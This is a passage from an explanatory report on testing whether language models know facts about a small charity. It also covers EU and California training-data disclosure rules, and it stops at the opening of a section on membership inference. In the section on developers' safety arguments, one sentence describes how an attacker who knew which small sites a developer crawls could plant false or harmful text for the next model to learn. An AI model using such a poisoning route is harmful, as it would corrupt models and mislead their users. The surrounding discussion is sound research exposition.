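A chatbot can produce the same sentence about who founded the Tarn Valley Water Trust whether it has learned the answer or is guessing. One reply is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, even when it is correct. Researchers get better evidence by comparing the answers when they repeat the question, reword it, or substitute an organisation that doesn't exist. They also ask the model whether it knows the answer and examine its activations.

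Many of these studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

### Asking the same question many times

A chatbot normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. If the model has learned a fact well, its answer should stay the same, while a guess should vary. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applied this idea to 238 passages generated by GPT-3, most of them about individual people. The method needs only the model's text, so it also works on commercial chatbots, though its most accurate version took a lot of computing.

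Counting different wordings would exaggerate the variation, because "The trust began in 2009" and "It dates from 2009" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore sorted replies by meaning. Two replies went into the same group if each implied the other. The researchers then measured how widely the replies spread across the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple form of this measure:

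H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of replies in group k. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when the trust began, and seven replies give 2009, two give 2007 and one gives 1998. The semantic entropy is:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten replies that all agree have an entropy of 0 nats, and ten that all differ have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

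Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, with ten replies to each question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. They also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who, more like a small charity, had a Wikipedia page but little else about them online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, turned each claim into questions, and asked GPT-4 each question three more times. The spread of the answers identified false claims better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true.

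The grouping can wrongly make a model look uncertain when its replies differ only in precision. One model sometimes gave the launch of BSkyB's digital television service as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, and the method put these replies in separate groups because a year does not imply a specific date. The repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation, so *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a way to estimate the entropy with less.

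### Errors that never vary

A more serious problem is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, not mistakes a model learned from its training data.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats consistently. They drew 15 more replies for each wrong answer and classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 replies meant the same thing. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. It can do worse than chance (0.5) because self-consistent errors have zero entropy by definition, while right answers sometimes vary.

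Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed as common or became slightly more common. The largest model compared had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for today's leading models.

A second model can help catch errors that the first makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But two models can share a mistake if their developers trained them on the same web pages. If the newspaper story that misprinted the trust's founding year as 2007 was in both training corpora, both models might answer 2007 ten times out of ten.

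### Asking the model whether it knows

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, introduced two ways to measure a model's confidence. For P(True), the model proposes an answer and then gives the probability that it is true. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the researchers trained the model to predict whether it could answer a question before proposing an answer. The models predicted P(IK) well, but on new kinds of question the probabilities matched their success rate less closely.

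A model's reports of what it knows can be mostly accurate even if it has no insight into its own knowledge. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions in one conversation and, in another, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's "yes" or "no" agreed with its result on 90.7 per cent of questions. But it answered 92.7 per cent of the questions correctly, so always replying "yes" would have scored higher.

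Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from psychology:

d′ = z(share of right answers with a "yes") − z(share of wrong answers with a "yes")

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the model's "yes" carries no information, 1 is moderate, and 2.5 or more is close to perfect. The shares in this table follow from the published results.

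| Model | "Yes" when its answer was right | "Yes" when its answer was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 per cent | 53 per cent | 0.95 |
| GPT 5.2 | 95 per cent | 77 per cent | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 per cent | 88 per cent | 0.68 |

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can name the trust's founder, and it answers "yes" when asked whether it knows the name. On trivia questions, a "yes" is about 1.6 times as likely before a right answer as before a wrong one. If this also holds for small charities, which nobody has tested, the "yes" raises the chance to only 29 per cent.

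Training can improve these reports. Park and colleagues made many copies of small open models, each with slight random changes to its weights. If a copy said it knew an answer, it earned two points for then answering correctly and none for answering wrongly. Otherwise it earned one point. The researchers then moved the original weights towards those of the copies that scored best. After many rounds, the d′ of Qwen2.5 3B had risen from 0.29 to 1.02, higher than that of all three commercial models.

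To check that the models were not just reacting to familiar names, the researchers taught a smaller model facts about invented events and then trained it to report its knowledge of ordinary trivia. Its d′ for the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. This is good evidence that the skill carries over to new information, but it doesn't entirely rule out familiarity, because the model had practised half of the questions about the invented events and may have recognised those.

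### Reading the model's activations

Researchers can train a probe to predict from a model's activations whether an answer is right, instead of asking the model. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that probes work best on activations from the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For an open Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, probes on trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.85 at those words and 0.71 at the end of the reply, compared with 0.66 for P(True).

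Probes trained on one kind of task often fail on another. Orgad and colleagues found that probes carried over between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts, but otherwise did no better than simple measures based on token probabilities. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Correctness Is a Direction*. In two of three small models, the activation patterns that marked a correct answer were almost unrelated across three benchmarks. A probe for charities would therefore need training on similar questions with checked answers.

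Probes have also turned up facts that a model never states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. The researchers paired each of two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, which made eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B was more likely to generate the right answer in three of them, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, was 0.375. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true, K was 0.625. A probe of its activations ranked all eight pairs correctly.

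Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on three open models, sampling 1,000 replies to each question. On average, the probes found 40 per cent more knowledge than the best method that relied on the model's output. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 replies.

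Because the probe learned from labelled examples, it may have picked up general signs of a plausible answer. The researchers kept the tested facts out of its training, so it could not have learned them directly. They also compared rival answers to the same question, which is harder than spotting an implausible claim. Even so, the size of the gap is uncertain. Armstrong and colleagues also argued that models have unused knowledge, but their paper appears under a second, more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

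Outsiders cannot probe a commercial chatbot because its developer does not give them access to the activations. The finding still affects how the trust should interpret a failure, since a model that never names Miriam Holt may have learned the name but be unable to produce it.

### Organisations that do not exist

A model cannot have learned anything about a newly invented organisation, so its answers about one show how it behaves when guessing. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests models on invented businesses, events and products, such as a bookshop in Hong Kong. Models often recognise names they have made up themselves, so the researchers had two models invent names and a third combine them. The researchers then discarded any name that a web search found.

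GPT-4o treated 18.7 per cent of the invented names of businesses, events and products as real. The largest Llama 3.1 model accepted only 2.3 per cent of them, while a small Mistral model accepted 78.0 per cent. GPT-4o did worse on animals, plants, bacteria and medicines whose names were mixed from real ones, accepting 65.9 per cent. These models date from 2024, but later ones have the same problem.

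The wording of a question also affects how often models give false answers. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested models on 62,411 invented terms, festivals, conferences, elections and other names. The six models that took the full test gave false answers to 16.2 per cent of questions about whether something existed and 33.4 per cent of questions about what it meant. In a smaller version of the test, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 model, gave false answers to 41.6 per cent of questions about what invented terms meant. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, on its low reasoning setting, accepted only 4.7 per cent of invented events and works when asked whether they existed. It accepted 80.4 per cent when asked where something had taken place, which assumes that it happened. "Who founded the Tarn Valley Water Trust?" likewise assumes that the trust exists and had a founder.

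Invented names are useful stand-ins for obscure real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, the rate at which models declined to answer questions about invented names correlated at 0.777 with the rate for rare real names, but at only 0.306 with the rate for common ones. A model is therefore likely to respond to questions about a small charity much as it would to questions about an invented one.

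A model that declines to answer about invented names may still be unable to tell them from real ones. In *PhantomBench*, the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on well-known ones. Refusals can also contain false information about related subjects, which Jung and Gonen found in 11 of the 64 refusals they read.

It is hard to be sure that a name doesn't refer to anything real. Jung and Gonen kept only names that never appeared in the Dolma corpus, but a later web search for a sample of those names flagged 4.6 per cent of them as existing. For the trust, checking the charity register would be as important as searching the web.

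Good controls differ from the real case in only one respect. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the named entity in a real question with a fictional one of the same type and leaves every other word unchanged. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used real, fictional and made-up names to study what models treat as real. The researchers dropped five of 156 candidates because Llama 3.3 70B misjudged whether they existed, and four of the five were made up. That was sensible for their purpose, but a test of the trust should keep such names. If a model treats an invented charity as real, its answers show what it writes when it has no knowledge of an organisation.

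### Rewording and reversing the question

A model that has learned a fact should be able to give it in reply to different questions. Park and colleagues tested this by asking their trivia questions again in a format that allowed the model to reply "I don't know". They counted how often three results agreed: whether the model's original answer was right, whether it had said it knew the answer, and whether it attempted an answer in the new format. For Qwen2.5 7B, all three agreed on only 34.9 per cent of questions, not far above the 25 per cent expected if each were decided by a coin toss. Training in self-knowledge raised this to 55.5 per cent.

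Pan and colleagues used a harder kind of rewording in their test of disputed facts. One version of a question asked for Mother Teresa's date of birth, while the other replaced her name with a description, the Albanian-born nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity and won the 1979 Nobel Peace Prize. A model that fails only the second version may know the date but not have worked out who the clues describe. Clues also give a model more material for guessing.

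Reversing a question swaps its subject and answer, so "Who founded the Tarn Valley Water Trust?" becomes "Which organisation did Miriam Holt found?" A correct reply would be strong evidence of knowledge, since the reversed question contains no hint of a valley or of water. Models often learn a fact in one direction only, as the experiment with married couples showed, so a wrong reply would be weak evidence against it.

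### What a name gives away

An organisation's name can contain the answer to a question about it. In the Volvo example, the only right answer the model produced in 1,000 attempts was "Volvo", a word it could have copied from the question.

Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid such cases. They sorted 24 kinds of fact by whether the answer was hard to guess and whether only one answer was acceptable. They classed a country or a person's line of work as easy to guess, because there are few possibilities and some are much more common than others. They classed a founder or a headquarters as hard to guess, but these might have several acceptable answers. A headquarters, for example, could be a street, a town or a country. They chose spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and removed any question that contained its own answer.

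The Tarn Valley Water Trust's name indicates its purpose and also its region, since "tarn" is a northern English word for a mountain lake. A model guessing from the name would give much the same correct answer every time, so the semantic entropy would be close to zero even if the model had learned nothing about the trust.

### A test for the Tarn Valley Water Trust

The trust could run a useful test itself with a few hours' work and a small budget. It would first choose four facts that its name doesn't suggest and that have one clear answer: the founder's full name, the founding year, the surname of the first chair, and the name of the first weir it removed. It would leave out its purpose, region and river.

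Next, it would invent 19 charities with names of the same form, such as the Selder Valley Water Trust and the Corven Valley Water Trust, and check that none exists. It would ask the same questions about all 20 charities, changing only the name. Each question would come in three versions: a plain one, one that permits "I don't know", and one that asks for a best guess. With ten replies to each version, that makes:

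20 charities × 4 facts × 3 versions × 10 replies = 2,400 replies

Each reply should come from a new conversation, with web search off and no system prompt if the provider allows it. Otherwise the model could take the answer from a fetched page or from an earlier question.

The trust would mark every reply against its own facts, including replies about invented charities, so an answer of 2009 for the Selder Valley Water Trust would count as a match. Matches for the other charities show how often the model would produce the trust's details by guessing. Suppose the model gives 2009 in 9 of 30 replies about the trust and in 47 of 570 about the others, or 30 per cent against 8 per cent. That suggests some knowledge, but 2009 is evidently a fairly common guess. If the model names Miriam Holt in 21 of 30 replies about the trust and in none of the 570, guessing is not a reasonable explanation.

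The 30 replies come from one model and nearly identical prompts, so they are not 30 independent pieces of evidence. It is safer to compare each charity's total. If the model had learned nothing about the trust and the names were well matched, the trust would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting the highest total outright, or at most 1 in 100 with 99 invented charities.

| Pattern in the replies | What it shows about the model's knowledge |
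|---|---|
| "Miriam Holt" often for the trust and never for the others | The model has learned the founder's name |
| 2009 equally often for all 20 | 2009 is a habitual guess |
| Many different founders for all 20 | The model is inventing names and has shown no knowledge of the trust |
| The same wrong year for the trust only | The model has learned an error or is confusing the trust with another charity |
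| Varied answers for the trust, "I don't know" for the others | The model probably recognises the trust's name but has not shown that it knows these facts |
| "I don't know" for all 20 | The model states nothing about the trust, but may have learned something |

If the model's answers vary only when it is asked about the trust, that would fit the familiarity signal that Ferrando and colleagues found. Recognising a name can make a model less likely to refuse to answer, even when it lacks the fact.

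If the model declines every question, the trust could try an outsider's version of Gekhman and colleagues' ranking. It would list Miriam Holt among five possible founders, shuffle the order each time, and ask the model to choose. Random choice would pick Holt 20 per cent of the time. The trust should offer the same five names for the invented charities, because the model might pick "Miriam Holt" only because it is a likely name for a founder. If the model chose Holt in 80 per cent of replies about the trust and 25 per cent of replies about the invented charities, it would have some knowledge that the open questions had not revealed.

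The trust should not publish the names of its invented charities. Once the names are on the web, later training data may include them, and they will no longer be unseen names for models trained on that data.

Even the clearest result would not show which document the model learned from. If the model names Miriam Holt in every reply about the trust and in no others, some text used in its training almost certainly linked Holt to the trust. But the trust's "about" page, a newspaper story or a funder's report could each have led to the same replies. Showing that one document was responsible would require comparing this model with one trained without that document, which only the developer could do.

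A distinctive error helps narrow down where the model learned a fact. If the model gives 2007 for the trust and hardly ever for the invented charities, it likely got the date from the misprinted newspaper story. But it could equally have learned the date from any page that repeated it, and a test of facts cannot show which source it was. Membership tests instead start from a document's exact wording.

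## What do developers disclose about training data?

Questioning a model can show that it links Miriam Holt to the Tarn Valley Water Trust, but only the developer's files could show which documents it learned this from. For years, developers could keep those files to themselves. The European Union and California now require them to publish summaries of their training data, but neither law requires a list of the documents.

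Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The rule covers the large language models behind chatbots, and free and open-source models are not exempt. It took effect for new models on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market on that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026.

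### What the EU template requires

Developers must follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, from pretraining to post-training, but not pages that a model fetches while it answers, unless the developer also trains the model on them. The amount of detail required depends on where the data came from.

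| Source of the data | What the developer must publish | What the trust could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets, including Common Crawl | The name of each large dataset and a link to it | Which public collections might include its pages |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Nothing about whether a local newspaper sold its archive |
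| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Probably nothing |
| The developer's own crawling | Crawler names, dates, kinds of site, and a list of the largest domains | Which crawlers to look for in its website's visitor logs |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used any, and from which of its services | Whether staff members' chats might have been used |
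| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | Nothing about its own pages |

The template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, although it consists of crawled web pages. A developer must name any public dataset that, after filtering, makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its type used in training. The developer doesn't have to list the websites in the dataset. The domain list covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or paid someone else to crawl. If the trust's website reached a model through Common Crawl, the developer could leave the site's address out of the summary and still comply.

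MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about how many domains developers must list. The template calls for the "top 10 %" of all domain names, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. On the most natural reading, a developer that crawled 34.2 million domains, as Common Crawl did in November 2026, would list about 3.4 million. If the phrase instead means the sites that together supplied 10 per cent of the text, the list would be far shorter. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

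The Commission's explanatory notice adds to the uncertainty by calling the list a summary in "narrative form", which a developer might take as permission to describe its sources in general terms. The template is clearer, since it requires a list and suggests a downloadable file.

Even a complete list would probably leave out the trust's website, because it has six pages and Common Crawl gathered an average of 64 pages per domain in that crawl. The websites of the newspapers that wrote about the trust might be large enough to appear, but listing their domains would not show whether the developer had used either story.

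The template requires developers to give the amount of training text only as one of three bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The largest corpus in the middle band could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Developers don't have to publish the mix of sources, so readers couldn't tell from a summary how much of the text came from charities or local news.

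A voluntary measure might help the trust more. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from particular domains that are not on the list. The trust could write to a developer to ask about the trust's website. The developer could refuse to answer, and even if it had not used the website, it might have used copies of the trust's text from other sites.

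The trust could not get the answer from the AI Office either, because the Office does not check whether a developer used a specific work. It can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What developers have published

In the first months, the largest developers published almost nothing in the required form. In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller reproduced the full training-data descriptions for new models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, each a single paragraph long. OpenAI's description for GPT-5 listed public information from the internet and information from partners, users, human trainers and researchers.

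OpenAI (2026) used almost exactly the same sentence in its system card for GPT-5.5, so the description does not distinguish one model's training data from the other's. As of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a summary that followed the template, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began and three months after the system card. It lists the name and postal address of OpenAI's Irish company, where the trust could send a question. It puts the training text in the band above 10 trillion tokens.

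OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September. OpenAI states that Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, so this summary has to cover the original training data itself. But the information about types and quantities of data applies to Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If a later release included newer web pages, the trust could not tell from this version of the summary which release was trained on them.

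The size bands give very little information about how models differ. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of published summaries, compared 11 entries and found six in the highest band and five in the middle one. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5 were in the highest band, as was an open model with only 3 billion parameters. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticised the Commission for choosing broad ranges over the exact figures that Open Future had proposed.

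### How researchers rate the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin searched for summaries when enforcement began and reported the results in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found 39 summaries, graded 38 of them, and judged that another 20 models needed one. Most of the graded summaries received a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness, which depends on whether people can act on the information.

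No developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl but did not say which of its crawls. Each crawl captures different pages at different times. If the trust knew which crawls a developer had used, it could look for its pages in them and see which versions the developer might have used. It still wouldn't know whether those versions had passed the developer's filters.

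Some developers, including Mistral, also left out the names of their crawlers. Without a name, an organisation can't recognise the crawler in its visitor logs or block it by name. Other summaries used vague wording. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a given date, so a reader can't tell when the rest was collected. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter out illegal content, so a reader can't tell whether it used them on a particular model.

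The researchers also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI linked to its own from a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its documentation for each model. A summary may therefore exist even if an organisation searches for it and finds nothing.

AIAL's count of missing summaries is less certain than its count of published ones. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL counted Sol's summary as missing, but acknowledged that OpenAI might not need a separate one if it had built Sol from Luna. Google used one document for a family of models. The researchers thought this hid differences in how Google had trained them.

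By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. In August the researchers had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published summaries too. The table shows some of the grades.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
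| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

These grades reflect AIAL's own scoring method. AIAL gave the GPT-5.5 summary about 68 out of 100 for transparency and 48 for usefulness, and noted that it followed the template's structure. So a developer can fill in every section and still give the trust nothing it can use. The high grades for Apertus, whose developers trained it on open data, show that the template allows a fuller account.

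The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers first published in 2023, scores companies on a wider range of disclosures, including computing power and the effects of their products. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed some of the criteria and added companies, so individual companies had not necessarily become more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The 2025 edition came out before most of the EU summaries.

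### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said these companies had not published a training-data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

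Companies must answer a formal request. If a company does not, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company for failing to respond. The Commission can also order changes or fine a developer for breaking the underlying rules. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in their dealings with the Office, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and the requests as a sign that the grace period is over.

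The number of summaries AIAL had found doubled between August and December, but enforcement may not be the only reason. Developers released new models in those months, and the researchers may have become better at finding the documents. Microsoft has also published summaries for some old models, such as Phi-1, well ahead of the 2027 deadline.

The answers go to the Commission, so the trust would not see them unless the Commission or the company published them. The AI Office has also opened a tool for complaints. If the trust complained that a developer had left the domain list out of its summary, the trust could expect at most a better summary, because the Office does not investigate individual works.

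### California's law and the xAI case

California's law AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems that developers have made available to Californians since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

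OpenAI's California disclosure describes the training data for its systems together, in broad groups such as public material and data from partnerships. According to the disclosure, the company began collecting data around 2018. The trust could infer that the company might have collected the trust's website in any year since then, for any OpenAI model.

California's AB2013 has no penalties of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects California to enforce it through the state's general unfair competition law. The state has not defined how detailed a high-level summary must be, which is one of xAI's complaints.

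xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional arguments. The company argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague for a developer to know what it must publish. While it waited for a ruling, xAI published what it called a "high-level, limited disclosure" that did not reveal its trade secrets.

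In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he thought xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

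The judge accepted that information about datasets could in principle be a trade secret. But xAI had to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from common knowledge in the field, and it had not done so, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

The argument about speech depends on how strictly courts should review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling reason and a rule closely fitted to it. Judge Bernal instead treated the summaries as probably being commercial speech, which gets less protection. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the law, argues for an even more lenient test for accurate information about products. California's lawyers say the summaries help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from. xAI argues that consumers care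 how well a model works and that only its rivals would use the details.

An appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so a ruling would not settle the constitutional questions.

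Sokhansanj points out that xAI's arguments could also threaten other laws that require companies to disclose information, including in finance and health. The result would probably change little for the trust, since even if California won completely, the trust would have only descriptions of whole datasets.

### Arguments for secrecy

xAI's motion gives the trade-secret argument in some detail. The company says that a model's quality depends on data its rivals lack, and gives the example of legal texts. Many developers would take these from courts' websites, but one might also use a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia. A rival that learned of this source could copy it at once. xAI treats the size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them as secrets too.

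Open Future replies that the main developers all pretrain on much the same data, which is whatever public data they can get. If so, their lists of top domains would be nearly identical and would reveal no secrets. Warso and Keller suspect that developers would rather not make this similarity obvious, and that they were also delaying until enforcement began.

Both sides could be partly right, because developers may draw on the same public web and still differ in what they license, what they filter out and how often they repeat each part. The EU template already lets them keep most of this secret, since they don't have to reveal the exact mix or name their licensed sources. The domain list is the main exception. Open Future's prediction about it remains untested for the large developers, since AIAL found no such list in August.

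Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published California disclosures without apparent difficulty, which weakens the claim that compliance must expose trade secrets. xAI's own limited disclosure also weakens it. But these documents are so general that they show only that vague disclosure is harmless, and they are poor evidence of how much a full list of sources would harm a developer.

Trade secrets are a much weaker reason for refusing to answer the trust's letter. A rival would gain almost nothing from learning whether a developer had used one six-page website. The developer could reasonably worry about answering millions of such letters, because together the answers would amount to a list of its sources. It could reduce that risk by answering only people who can prove they control the website. Search engines require similar proof before they show a site's owner its search data.

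Developers also cite safety. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it was withholding details of the model, including how it had built the dataset, for reasons of competition and safety. Someone who knew which small sites a developer crawled could, for example, plant false or harmful text on them for the next model to learn. This risk is a better reason to keep future crawling plans secret than to hide where old data came from, although disclosing old sources would also reveal some future ones if the developer returns to the same sites. Attackers can already see which sites Common Crawl visits by looking at its public archive.

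Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to say little, because naming a source might give plaintiffs evidence. The social network Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and AIAL found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. AIAL also found that developers' summaries mentioned none of the data sources involved in current lawsuits. But one of the EU rule's stated purposes is to help rights holders enforce their rights, so the risk of giving plaintiffs evidence is a weak objection to the rule.

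### Does a developer know what it used?

A copyright case against Meta raises doubts about the assumption behind these arguments, that a developer could give a full answer if it wanted to. At a hearing in September 2026, the claimants pointed out that Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material for its AI. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge called the likelihood of Meta having used only nine "rather fanciful".

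The judge's remark is not a finding that Meta used other issues. If Meta did use others, there are at least two possible explanations. Meta may have known about them and failed to disclose them, or its search of its files may have missed them. A search for magazine titles, for example, would miss an article copied to another website without the magazine's name. It could also miss a scanned issue stored in a large collection under a meaningless file name, if cleaning software had removed the cover and page headings that identified it.

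Developers have misjudged the contents of their own corpora. The developers of RefinedWeb could have sincerely said that they had not used Wikipedia, but they would have been wrong, because the corpus included copies of Wikipedia text from other sites. A list of the corpus's domains would have been misleading for the same reason.

The European Commission also lets developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 leave gaps in their summaries if the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to recover. They must state and justify any gaps. The exception is reasonable when a developer has deleted intermediate files, but it means the 2027 deadline will not produce a complete account of every older model.

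A developer that has kept its final training text can search it for the trust's name, the phrase "Miriam Holt set up the trust" and other distinctive passages. This is much more informative than a list of sources because it can find copies at any web address. The search could still miss paraphrases and synthetic text based on the trust's pages. A developer that has kept only the raw crawl can show that it collected a page, but may have to rerun its filters to learn whether the page was used in training.

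Lawsuits can force a developer to run such searches, though the public may never see the results. For example, xAI's motion cites a court order that protects confidential training data in a case against OpenAI. The Tarn Valley Water Trust is unlikely to sue over six web pages, but if it writes to a developer instead, it should ask how the developer searched. A developer that checked only the list of domains it had crawled itself could truthfully reply that it had found nothing, even if the trust's "about" page had entered its training data through Common Crawl.

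## Can outsiders detect whether an organisation's documents were used?

A developer may ignore the Tarn Valley Water Trust's letter or search only part of its files before replying. The trust, or a researcher helping it, could then use membership inference, a statistical test of whether a particular text was in a model's training corpus. The tester gives the model the exact wording of a document and measures how well it predicts each token.

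### The likelihood of a text

Training on a text makes it more probable under the model, so the simplest test measures that probability. The score, L, is the average log-probability per token, which is the training loss per token with its sign reversed. Anyone can calculate it for a model with published weights, but commercial chatbots usually return only text, not the probabilities.

A high score can also mean that a text is easy to predict. "Please contact us by email or telephone" scores well in any model. Maini, Jia and colleagues, in *LLM Dataset Inference*, point out that tests based only on likelihood therefore flag many simple sentences that were never in the training data. One correction compares the score with the size of the text after a file-compression program has shrunk it. Another, called Min-K%, averages only the least probable tokens, such as unusual names. The most direct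 correction uses a reference model, ideally one that closely resembles the tested model but did not train on the text:

score = L under the tested model − L under the reference model

Suppose the trust's "about" page has an average log-probability of −2.60 under the tested model and −2.63 under the reference model. Its score is the difference, 0.03. Both models give a stock phrase a high probability, so it scores close to zero.

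The tester then sets a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more used texts but also flags more unused ones. The AUROC, or AUC, summarises this trade-off as the probability that a randomly chosen used text scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. For an accusation about one document, a more useful figure is the share of used texts that the test flags (the true-positive rate) when it flags only 1 per cent of unused texts (the false-positive rate).

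### Why early tests looked successful

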